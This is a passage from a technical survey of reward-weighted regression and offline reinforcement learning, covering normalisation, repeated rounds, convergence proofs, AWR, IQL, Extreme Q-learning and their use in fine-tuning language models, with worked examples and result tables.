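When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, dropping Z(x) gives more weight to easy prompts. At β = 0.5, Z(x) is 1.06 for a prompt that the reference model gets right 1% of the time and 6.75 for one it gets right 90% of the time. With linear weights, the easier prompt gets 90 times as much total weight as the harder one, because it contributes more correct answers to the training set.

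Whether that is a fault depends on the objective. The lower bound on expected reward holds for the average over all prompts only if the linear weights stay unnormalised. Dividing them by each prompt's expected reward gives a bound on the average of log J(x) instead, where raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. Replacing r with exp(r/β) in the original bound shows that training with unnormalised exponential weights maximises a lower bound on the average of exp(r/β) over all prompts. A few high-scoring prompts can dominate that average.

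With several responses per prompt, dividing by the estimated Z(x) avoids the problem. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before exponentiating removes the arbitrary offset but not the rest of Z(x). This subtraction leads to the advantage-based weights common in training on logged data.

### What happens when the procedure repeats?

A single round can only reweight what the reference model already produces. If good responses are rare, few of them appear in the sample, and the natural remedy is to sample again from the improved model. But each new round also changes the target. With exact fits and exponential weights, the first round gives a policy proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), the second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is

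π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the optimum of the original objective with temperature β/k. With linear weights, k rounds give π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) r(y)^k. The table shows how the probability of C changes in the three-response example. For the linear weights, it uses rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to keep the weights positive.

| Rounds | C, exponential weights (β = 1) | KL from π₀, exponential weights | C, linear weights |
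| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 8 | over 0.99 | 1.60 | 0.94 |

The original model still appears in both formulas, but its influence fades as the reward term grows. Repeating the procedure therefore takes the model past π* for the chosen β, towards the policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. This is desirable if the reward captures exactly what we want, but dangerous if it comes from an imperfect reward model.

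There are two ways to repeat the procedure and keep the anchor. One is to plan the number of rounds and raise the temperature to match. Four exact rounds at β = 4 give the same policy as one round at β = 1, but the weights in each round are much less extreme. The other is to sample from the current policy π_k and multiply each weight by π_ref(y|x)/π_k(y|x). The target then remains π* in every round, and once the model reaches π*, all the weights equal one. However, the ratio is a product over tokens, so it can vary wildly for long responses.

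With 0/1 rewards, linear weights and exact fitting, a second round changes nothing, because after the first round every response is correct and has a weight of one. Repeated filtering can help a language model only because, in practice, fits are inexact and samples are limited. A model that has learned from the easier prompts may then find its first correct answers to harder ones.

### Does repetition reach the best policy?

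EM methods in general only guarantee that the objective never falls, and they can stop at a local optimum or a saddle point. Whether reward-weighted regression always finds the best policy remained an open question until Štrupl and colleagues proved that it does under idealised conditions. They used linear weights and treated problems with many steps, in which the weight of an action is its Q-value, meaning the expected total reward after taking it. Write Q_n(s, a) for the Q-value under the current policy π_n, and V_n(s) for the value of state s. An exact fit gives

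π_{n+1}(a|s) = π_n(a|s) Q_n(s, a) / V_n(s)

The new probability of an action is the share of the state's value that the action provided, as in Hinton's relative payoff procedure.

This update never makes the policy worse. Suppose the agent uses the new policy for one step and then returns to the old one. Its expected reward is the average of Q_n² under the old policy, divided by V_n. That exceeds V_n by Var(Q_n)/V_n, and a variance can't be negative. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 0.61 and the value is 0.70, so the expected reward rises by 0.87, from 0.70 to 1.57.

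The policy stops improving only when all the actions it still takes are equally good, but by then it may have stopped taking the best action. Štrupl and colleagues rule this out by requiring strictly positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, the ratio of a better action's probability to a worse one's eventually grows by at least a fixed factor every round, and the policy converges to an optimal one.

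When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the gap between the current value and the optimal value shrinks at least geometrically, but it can shrink more slowly in continuous problems. The speed depends on the ratio between rewards. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2, the odds of the better one double every round, but with rewards of 101 and 102, doubling takes about 70 rounds. Adding a large constant to make every reward positive therefore slows convergence.

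The proof assumes exact Q-values and a separate, freely adjustable probability for every action in every state. Štrupl and colleagues illustrate it on a small grid of four rooms, where the method converged smoothly in 100 runs from random starting policies. For a neural network, which shares parameters across states, they expect convergence to a local optimum at best. For language models, it also matters that the policy the method converges to maximises reward with no KL penalty.

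### How often should the samples be refreshed?

Štrupl and colleagues assume that the learner fits each set of weighted samples perfectly before collecting new ones. At the other extreme, policy-gradient methods collect new samples after every gradient step. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the range in between with a method called RE(S), which samples from the current policy, takes S gradient steps on the reward-weighted loss, and then samples again.

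With S = 1 this is REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm. The gradient of E₀[r(y) log π_θ(y)] at π_θ = π₀ equals the gradient of the expected reward, so REINFORCE takes one step of reward-weighted regression and then changes the target. With a larger S, the later steps continue to reduce the forward KL from a fixed target, the sampling policy multiplied by the reward, and no longer follow the gradient of expected reward. As S grows, each stage approaches the exact fit that Štrupl and colleagues analysed.

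How often to refresh the samples matters in practice, because copying new parameters from the training software to the text-generation software after every step takes effort. Engineers generally consider fresh samples important for policy gradients, but methods that rarely refresh them have also worked well.

Wang and colleagues analyse a bandit with K actions, positive average rewards and a single best action. The policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each action and converts these logits into probabilities with a softmax. They use the exact average gradient, as if every batch contained infinitely many samples. They prove that, with a small enough learning rate, the policy converges to the best action for every fixed S.

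They also show that the gap between the current expected reward and the best possible one eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps. This is because one step reduces a gap of d by an amount proportional to d², so each halving of the gap takes about twice as many steps as the one before. This result is consistent with the geometric rate of Štrupl and colleagues, who count rounds of exact fitting, because an exact fit takes more and more gradient steps as the policy approaches certainty.

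The choice of S matters only in an initial phase, when each round closes a roughly constant share of the gap regardless of how many steps it contains. A very large S therefore wastes steps on an outdated target. In a simulation with 100 actions, where the best action started with a probability of 0.7, larger values of S made slower progress at first but later caught up. With a starting probability of 0.9 and a smaller learning rate, the curves for different values of S mostly overlapped.

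Stale samples can even be better when the starting policy is poor. Let x be the initial probability of the best action, and suppose there are at least three actions. As x becomes small, the number of steps REINFORCE needs grows at least as fast as x^−(K−1). With S proportional to 1/x, the number of steps needed grows no faster than (1/x) log(1/x). For x = 0.01 and K = 10, these expressions equal 10¹⁸ and about 460. Both omit constant factors, so they don't predict actual step counts.

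Policy gradient changes the policy in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. When the best action is rare, this means moving probability to a decent action that is already common. The policy soon takes this second-best action almost every time, the best action becomes rarer still, and the gradient toward it nearly vanishes. Reward weighting multiplies the best action's probability by a larger factor than any other action's, so its odds always rise if the model fits the target closely enough.

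In one of the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the best action had a reward of 1, the second-best 0.7 and the others 0.3. REINFORCE improved quickly, then stayed for a long time at a gap of 0.3 from the best reward, the same gap as always taking the second-best action. With S = 512, the policy progressed steadily to a gap near zero. In another simulation, three actions had rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89 and starting probabilities of 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.8995. The formula π₀ r^k implies that exact fitting would need 67 rounds there to raise the best action's probability above one half, so the policy reliably escapes suboptimal actions but may do so slowly.

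The assumption of infinite samples matters most when stale data seems most useful. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples have only a 0.16% chance of including a correct answer, and extra gradient steps on those samples can't raise the weight of an answer that isn't among them. The result from Wang and colleagues is more relevant when the best response is uncommon but still appears in most batches. Even then, they did not test language models, whose shared parameters may behave differently from independent logits.

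## What changes when the data is fixed in advance?

Repeating the reward-weighted procedure requires new samples, which are not always available. A company may have only the logs of a chatbot it has retired, or a robot may be too expensive to run by trial and error. Researchers developed most offline reinforcement learning methods for simulated robots. These robots take many actions in a row, so the learner has to estimate the value of each action.

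### Why value estimates go wrong

The targets in Q-learning include the highest Q-value in the next state. That maximum is taken over every possible action, including actions that never appear in the data, for which the network's output is a guess. Some guesses are too high and some too low, and the maximum picks out the high ones.

Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will average about 1.77. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the target for the action that led to the state. If every state is like this one, the error grows by about another 0.77 with each step back.

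A learner that can act would soon try the overrated action, receive less reward than it estimated and lower its estimate. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) identifies the lack of this correction as a major problem for standard algorithms on fixed data, because the policy exploits errors in the Q-function that no observed outcome will correct. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop in which the policy shifts towards overrated actions and so moves further from the data, to where the estimates are even less reliable.

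One remedy, conservative Q-learning, adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The penalty's strength is hard to choose. On a simulated task with two cubes, Lin and colleagues found that a coefficient of 2 kept the policy's actions closest to the data, but a coefficient of 10 gave the highest success rate. Coefficients above 10 lowered success without bringing the actions closer to the data.

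Weighted regression avoids the problem in a different way. Compare what the two kinds of learner maximise:

- Q-maximisation: E[Q(s, a)], with a sampled from π_θ
- weighted regression: E[w(s, a) log π_θ(a|s)], with a taken from the log

Q-maximisation evaluates Q at whatever actions the policy currently prefers. Weighted regression computes weights only for logged actions, which have recorded outcomes, so an action with an overestimated value has no term in the loss if it was never logged.

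When a language model's whole response counts as one action, the logged data already contains the reward for each response, and there is no Q-function to learn. A reward model can still overestimate the rewards of new responses. PPO keeps sampling new responses, but this doesn't correct the reward model's overestimates unless people also judge those responses.

### Whose distribution gets tilted?

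With logged data, the data source μ takes the place of the reference model. Minimising the average of −exp(r/β) log π_θ over responses from μ fits the model to

π(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_μ(x)

where Z_μ(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under μ. This is the optimum of an objective with the penalty β KL(π ‖ μ). Starting from a copy of π_ref doesn't change the target, although it does affect a run that stops early.

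To aim at π* instead, each example's weight needs an extra factor, π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). Suppose an older and worse model wrote the log for the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the targets are:

| Response | Reference | Data source | Ratio π_ref/μ | Target, plain weights | Target, with the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
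| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Plain weights more than quadruple C's probability but leave A, the worst response, as the most likely. The ratio fixes this, but it makes each example of C count 47 times as much as an example of A, compared with 7 times under plain weights. The result therefore depends heavily on how many copies of C happen to be in the log.

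The variance is much larger for long responses. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 2. A response one standard deviation above the average then has about 55 times the weight of a response one standard deviation below it. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) notes that this kind of correction, called importance sampling, increases variance, and omits it. The ratio also requires the probability of each response under μ. If people wrote the responses, no such number exists, and a developer would have to fit a model of μ first.

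Anchoring on the data source isn't always a drawback. If experts wrote the log, μ may be a better anchor than π_ref.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strength of the anchor adjustable. In the notation used so far, its target is proportional to μ(a|s)^k exp(Q(s, a)/β), and the weight on a logged action is μ(a|s)^(k−1) exp(A(s, a)/β), where A is the advantage. At k = 1 the weight is simply exp(A(s, a)/β). At k = 0 the target does not depend on how often an action appears in the log, provided that μ sometimes takes it. As k grows, the policy increasingly imitates the most common actions, whatever their value. In the example above, C's probability is 0.67 at k = 0, 0.23 at k = 1 and 0.03 at k = 2.

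Their algorithm raises k when the policy's actions become too improbable under μ and lowers it when they are more probable than required. To compute these probabilities, it also has to fit a model of μ. For text, k = 0 would bring back the problem with entropy bonuses, because a language model gives almost every string nonzero probability, so requiring only that a response be possible under μ excludes almost nothing.

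### Advantage-weighted regression

When actions follow one another, the obvious score for an action is its return, meaning the total reward from that step onwards. In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), Peng and colleagues subtract a baseline from the return before exponentiating it. Training then consists of two supervised problems, both averaged over the log:

- value loss: E[(R(s, a) − V(s))²]
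- policy loss: −E[exp((R(s, a) − V(s))/β) log π_θ(a|s)]

R is the return and V is a learned estimate of the average return from each state under μ, so R − V estimates the advantage. Peng and colleagues derive the policy loss by maximising the expected improvement over μ while limiting the policy's KL divergence from μ.

Subtracting V(s), like dividing by a prompt's normaliser, keeps states with high returns from dominating the loss without changing the target within each state.

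AWR also caps the weights, since a rare large advantage could otherwise produce a very large gradient. With a cap of 20, for example, every advantage above about 3β gets the same weight, so the target is no longer exactly exponential.

Peng and colleagues first tested AWR on simulated robots that could collect new data. On a four-legged robot, the older reward-weighted regression scored 181, AWR 5,067 and soft actor-critic 5,909. On a two-legged walker, the three methods scored 406, 5,813 and 5,805 respectively. AWR did much worse than soft actor-critic on a humanoid (4,996 against 8,048). Removing the baseline clearly hurt performance, and so did discarding data from earlier policies.

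"Advantage-Weighted Regression" also tested its method, AWR, on fixed logs of a million steps each, collected by policies trained with soft actor-critic. AWR matched or beat those policies. Standard Q-learning methods did poorly, often worse than plain imitation.

AWR needs neither a Q-function nor a model of μ, but it weights an action by what happened next in the log. If a driver made a good turn and then got lost, the turn gets a low weight. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, class AWR as a one-step method because it improves on the logged behaviour only once. They describe such methods as simple and stable, but say their final performance may be limited. But they also prove that a multi-step method, which improves the policy repeatedly, ends at the same policy as a one-step method when its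 regularisation coefficient is 1, under assumptions that include deterministic transitions.

### Learned Q-values

Two methods from 2020 replace the recorded return with a learned Q-value. *AWAC* (2020), short for advantage-weighted actor-critic, uses these losses (leaving out the discount that most papers apply to later rewards):

- Q loss: E[(r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²], with a′ sampled from π_θ
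- policy loss: −E[exp(A(s, a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)]

Here A(s, a) is Q(s, a) minus the average Q-value of the policy's own actions in s. Q-values can combine information from different trajectories. If one driver made a good turn but then got lost, and another drove on successfully from the junction it led to, the turn can still have a high Q-value. The method needs no model of μ, and the paper reports that this makes it far less conservative than methods that fit one, and better at learning from new data later.

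*Critic Regularized Regression* (CRR, 2020) has almost the same policy loss. It argues against AWR's use of returns, giving an example with two options in which AWR favours the wrong one at every temperature. A return includes the luck of a single outcome, whereas a Q-value is an average over outcomes. Exponentiating an accurate Q-value therefore avoids the driver's optimism in the bridge example.

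CRR also has a binary version, which gives a logged action a weight of 1 if its advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy then imitates only the better actions, and none of them counts more than another.

Both methods evaluate Q at actions that may not be in the data. To estimate the advantage, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) compares the logged action with one sampled from the current policy, and *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) averages over several samples. The Q loss also uses the policy's actions. Weighted regression reduces the problem by keeping the policy near the data, but a neural network can still produce actions unlike any in its training data.

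Lin and colleagues measured how far this goes by training three policies from the same starting point and counting the actions that fell outside a region meant to contain 95% of an imitation policy's actions. The share was 6.8% for imitation, 16.8% for Q-maximisation with a pull towards the data, and 31.3% for CRR. They interpret this as a result of the feedback loop. But even an exact exponential tilt would move probability towards rare actions with high estimated advantages. The tilt alone would produce the 31.3% if its weights averaged about six times as high outside the region as inside.

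### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) (IQL) removes the remaining queries about unseen actions. It has three losses, all averaged over logged data:

- V loss: E[|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)
- Q loss: E[(r + V(s′) − Q(s, a))²]
- policy loss: −E[exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β) log π_θ(a|s)]

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V fits the average Q-value of the logged actions. At τ = 0.9, errors count nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, so V moves closer to the Q-values of the best logged actions. Statisticians call this value an expectile. As τ approaches 1, it approaches the highest Q-value among logged actions, which is the maximum Q-learning needs, restricted to actions for which there is evidence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that offline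 learning can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions.

Fitting V and Q separately matters when transitions are random. The expectile loss for V gives more weight to better actions, while the Q loss averages over next states, so a lucky transition isn't mistaken for a good action.

### Extreme Q-learning

IQL's τ and β are separate settings, so its value function generally doesn't belong to the policy that its last loss fits. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, keep the other two losses and replace the V loss with

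E[exp(u/β) − u/β − 1], with u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives E_μ[exp((Q − V)/β)] = 1, and therefore

V(s) = β log E_μ[exp(Q(s, a)/β)]

This is the soft value, with μ as the reference. One temperature now sets both the values and the policy. The table compares IQL's V with the soft value for logged actions with Q-values of 0, 1 and 2 and frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%.

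| IQL's τ | Expectile | Temperature β | Soft value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | very large | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 0.99 | 1.94 | 0.05 | 1.92 |

At the minimum of this loss, the policy weights average to one in every state, so subtracting V has the same effect as dividing by the normaliser. This would help with datasets that have only one response per prompt, because a network V(x) can estimate β log Z_μ(x) from similar prompts.

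The name comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many independent draws tends to follow a Gumbel distribution if the draws have exponential tails. Q-learning repeatedly takes maxima, and Garg and colleagues found that errors from a soft actor-critic run fitted a Gumbel distribution better than a normal one. Assuming Gumbel errors and applying maximum likelihood gives the loss above, which they call Gumbel regression. The soft value minimizes this loss even if the errors are not Gumbel.

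The loss is harder to train with because of its exponential term, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge makes optimisation difficult. A logged action whose Q-value exceeds V by 10β adds about 22,000 to the loss.

They compared methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline control tasks. Averaging their scores by type of task gives:

| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Kitchen (3) |
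| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 51.9 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| AWAC | 50.1 | 18.0 | – |
| IQL | 77.0 | 63.0 | 53.3 |
| Extreme Q-learning, fixed settings | 80.6 | 64.3 | 67.0 |

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and success often requires combining parts of different logged routes. AWAC barely improves on imitation on this task. IQL does much better than AWAC even though it fits its policy with the same kind of exponential weights, so the gap probably comes from learning better value estimates.

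In *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Jiao and colleagues (2026) estimate the soft Q-value by learning a model of the rewards and next states from the log, then sampling from it to approximate the averages that define Q. Their error bound for the value-learning stage shrinks slowly as data is added when states and actions have many dimensions. With 20 dimensions and a smoothness index of 2, halving the bound takes about 64 times as much data. For a language model that uses no tools, the next state is known exactly, so only the reward would need a model. Their experiments compare whole algorithms and don't test different ways of turning values into a policy.

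### Is weighted regression the bottleneck?

By 2024, researchers commonly blamed poor value estimates for the disappointing results of offline reinforcement learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, suspected the next step, in which a learner extracts a policy from the values. They trained value functions without involving a policy, then compared three ways of using them:

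- AWR, with weights exp((Q − V)/β)
- a gradient method, which changes the policy's average action in the direction that raises Q, while a second term, c log π_θ(a|s), pulls it towards the logged actions
- best-of-N, applied to actions from an imitation policy, with Q as the score

The study comprised 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments, with varying amounts of data for the values and the policy. These are some of the average scores with IQL's value function:

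| Environment | AWR | Gradient | Best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Ant maze with varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm, camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method roughly matched or outperformed AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and value function. The gaps were largest when the data came from exploratory policies and so contained few good actions. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of value function. A sparse-reward version of the ant maze was an exception, which fits the large difference between AWAC and IQL in the D4RL scores. Park and colleagues concluded that practitioners should always use the gradient method instead of value-weighted imitation.

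They suggest three explanations. First, a weighted average of logged actions stays within their range, so if every logged steering angle lies between −10° and 10°, AWR can't learn to steer at 15°, while the gradient method can. Second, large weights make AWR rely on a few examples and overfit. Third, since every weight is positive, a large network can memorise all the logged actions, good and bad, and end up just imitating the data.

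The steering argument doesn't apply to text, because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted by small amounts. Peng and colleagues had already noted that methods such as soft actor-critic are hard to use with discrete actions because they need to differentiate Q with respect to the action. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to sample responses and reinforce those with high estimated rewards, as PPO does.

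Memorisation is a more serious concern for text. If a prompt has only one logged response, its loss is −w log π_θ(y|x). For any positive weight w, this loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of one. The weights then affect only how quickly the model learns each response and how it generalises to other prompts.

### Choosing actions at run time

The 2024 advice became harder to follow as researchers adopted flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through many small steps. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that weighted imitation is easy to implement but often less efficient at extracting a policy, while gradient methods are more direct but more complex. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that weighted regression, Q-maximisation and value-weighted sampling are all hard to stabilise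 with these policies. *Value Flows* (2025) uses best-of-N on fixed data and switches to a gradient method once the system can collect more data.

Lin and colleagues argue for best-of-N in general. They train a flow policy purely by imitation, freeze it, and use a separately trained Q-function to choose among its samples at run time. The table gives average success rates over 30 simulated tasks. Imitation alone succeeded 14% of the time.

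| Value function | Policy trained with its guidance | Frozen imitation policy with best-of-N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 48% | 68% |
| TRL, a method for distant goals | 51% | 57% |
| Ordinary Q-learning | – | 62% |

The TRL baseline uses a gradient method, so its row goes against the earlier result that gradients usually beat best-of-N. The evidence is fairly thin, however, because the two approaches tied in two of the six environments and more than half of the average gain came from one puzzle. The good result for ordinary Q-learning is easier to explain, since overestimating the value of unseen actions does less harm when the only candidates come from an imitation policy.

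Much of the improvement seems to come from choosing among samples at run time, whichever policy supplies them. On the puzzle, the guided IQL policy succeeded 32% of the time alone and 72% when the Q-function chose among four of its samples. The imitation policy reached 78% with sixteen samples. With standard deviations of about 8 and 11 points, the difference between 72% and 78% is too small to show that the policy should learn only by imitation.

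Weighted regression has also continued to improve. Han and colleagues still fit their policy with a weighted loss and report the best overall results on D4RL and the newer NeoRL2 benchmark. Park and colleagues' blanket advice against value-weighted imitation therefore looks too strong, even for robots.

Best-of-N can't choose a good action that the imitation policy never proposes, and more candidates mean more chances to include an overrated one. On the two-cube task, success rose from 5% with one candidate to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32. These small policies produced all 32 candidates in under half a millisecond, but a language model would have to write 32 complete responses to every prompt. Weighted regression puts the extra computation into training instead.

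## How have language models been trained with reward weights, and how well did it work?

In an early comparison on chatbots, reward-weighted regression did worse than both PPO and supervised fine-tuning. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters in several ways and asked GPT-4 to score its answers from 1 to 10. The model trained by reward-weighted regression averaged 5.62, compared with 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for supervised fine-tuning, which used no rewards.

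### Weights that barely select

Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 instructions and responses, which gave them the SFT baseline, and trained a reward model on public datasets of human comparisons. They then drew about 100,000 examples from the instruction data and the comparison data together, scored each one, and standardised the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Starting from the SFT model, they used these examples in four ways:

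- Reward-weighted regression multiplied each example's loss by exp(r/β), with β = 5.
- Filtering dropped every example with a below-average score.
- Conditional training put the score in front of each response, so the model learned what a response with a given score looks like. At test time the prompt asked for a score of 5.0.
- PPO took only the prompts and generated its own responses.

| Method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | A100 GPU hours |
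| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Most of the standardised scores were between −2.5 and 2.5. At β = 5, most weights are therefore between exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(0.5) = 1.65, so an example at the top of this range counts only 2.7 times as much as one at the bottom. If the scores are normally distributed, this weighting raises the average score of the training data by 0.2 standard deviations, while the filter, which drops the lower half, raises it by 0.8. Reward-weighted regression would have needed β = 1.25 to match the filter.

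The weights were also a poor way to compare responses. In instruction datasets, which usually have one response per prompt, the weights mostly favoured some prompts over others. Standardising rewards over the whole dataset does not remove the reward model's arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

This explanation is an inference, and Hu and colleagues reported only one value of β. Flat weights can explain why the method didn't help, but not why it did harm. Training with equal weights is just more fine-tuning, so the new examples were probably worse than those used to train the SFT baseline. The comparison datasets contain responses that people rejected, and Hu and colleagues appear to have included them in training. Filtering also scored below SFT in the GPT-4 evaluation, which fits this account, although human reviewers ranked it above SFT.

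The style of the answers probably affected the results too. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should come first, the reward-weighted model answered only "Technological progress", and GPT-4 gave it 4 out of 10. The instruction data included Flan v2, a collection of language tasks with many very short answers. If half the examples are short answers scoring −1 and half are full answers scoring 1, the short answers still get 40% of the total weight at β = 5 and 12% at β = 1. The human reviewers, who also ranked reward-weighted regression last, judged richness, clarity and friendliness but not truthfulness, which gave them good reason to mark short answers down.

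Conditional training did about as well as PPO with the same examples and scores, so the data must have contained enough information to train a good model. A conditionally trained model learns from bad responses without imitating them at test time, because the requested score separates them from the good ones. When Hu and colleagues requested a score of −5 for a question about time management, the model replied with a garbled request for some Python code. Requesting a score of 5.0 when few examples scored above 2.5 selects much more strongly than a weight of 1.65.

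PPO took eleven times as many GPU hours as either method that used all the examples. Part of that gap comes from the software, since Hu and colleagues applied only one of the available optimisations to text generation. They also did not tune carefully, so the result is weak evidence against reward weighting in general.

### Filtering as a weight of 0 or 1

Filtering is reward-weighted regression with weights of 0 and 1. Three well-known versions differ in which responses they keep. STaR (2022) has a model write solutions to problems with known answers and keeps the solutions that reach the correct answer. RAFT (2023) samples several responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. ReST (2023) generates a large batch, fine-tunes on the responses whose reward is above a threshold, and raises the threshold in stages.

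These rules lead to different targets. In the earlier three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A threshold that excludes only A gives B 60% and C 40%. Raising the threshold to exclude B as well gives C 100%. Exact training on the best of three samples makes the model itself follow the best-of-3 policy, so users get roughly best-of-3 quality while the model generates only one response.

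*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) identifies a systematic bias towards easier questions when training answers are filtered by correctness. It treats this filtering as forward-KL training in which each question is weighted in proportion to the model's accuracy on it.

At first, the bias favors questions of medium difficulty. If a model gets a question right with probability p, the question supplies correct answers in proportion to p, but the divergence from the filtered model to the starting model is −log p, which shrinks as p rises. The product, −p log p, is the amount of loss that training on the question can remove. It equals 0.05 for a success rate of 1%, 0.23 for 10%, 0.37 for 37% and 0.09 for 90%. The hardest questions therefore have little influence at first, even though the model has the most to learn from them.

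Keeping the same number of correct answers per question removes the bias among questions the model has solved at least once, but questions it has never solved are still left out of the training set. With 16 attempts, a question the model gets right 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of being included.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* also points out that reinforcement learning with 0/1 rewards has a similar form. The gradient of a question's success rate p is p times the average gradient of log π_θ over correct answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which changes the factor from p to √(p/(1 − p)). For success rates of 1% and 90%, the factors are 0.10 and 3, a ratio of 30 instead of 90. Switching from filtering to GRPO would therefore reduce the imbalance between hard and easy questions but not remove it.

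### Advantage weights with a clipped ratio

Filtering ignores how good a response is once it has passed. Baheti and colleagues (2024) kept more of that information in Advantage-Leftover Lunch, or A-LoL, which weights logged responses by their advantage. As Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, set it out, the method moves the parameters in the direction

E[A(x, y) × (π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) × ∇ log π_θ(y|x)], with y sampled from π_ref

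The ratio corrects for the difference between the current model and the model that generated the logged data. Without clipping, this is the exact gradient of the expected advantage. Advantage-weighted regression omits the ratio.

A-LoL clips the ratio to a band around 1 to keep training stable. If training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.1%, the ratio for the whole response is 1.22. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, most long responses would therefore soon reach one edge or the other, where their weight is 0.8 or 1.2 times the advantage. In the form that Du and colleagues analyse, the clipped ratio still multiplies log π_θ, so these responses still affect the model. The method then behaves much like supervised learning with weights linear in the advantage.

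Du and colleagues object that clipping hides small differences in reward, giving the example of two responses that score 100 and 99 and end up with nearly equal probabilities. The objection seems misdirected, because the example uses a simplified version of A-LoL that weights responses by raw reward. Those weights give probabilities of 50.3% and 49.7% even without clipping. A-LoL itself subtracts a baseline from the reward. With a baseline of 99.5, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so training makes the first response more likely and either makes the second less likely or drops it.

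The conversation-tuning method of Mukherjee and colleagues also uses linear weights, so a useful clarifying question gets no credit if the model then gives a wrong answer that earns zero reward. The model can still learn to ask that question if it appears more often in successful conversations.

### Variational Alignment with Re-weighting

Du and colleagues' own method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), returns to the exponential weights exp(r/β)/Z(x) from the forward KL to π*. Its new part is the way it estimates Z(x). A proper estimate needs several responses to each prompt, and VAR borrows responses to other prompts instead. One training step goes as follows:

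1. Take a batch of B prompts with one response each. Du and colleagues used B = 8.
2. Score every response as an answer to every prompt, which gives 64 scores.
3. Compute the reference model's probability of every response given every prompt.
4. For each prompt xᵢ, compute Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ, yⱼ)/β) π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ).
5. Multiply the loss on each prompt's own response by exp(r(xᵢ, yᵢ)/β)/Ẑ(xᵢ), and update the model.

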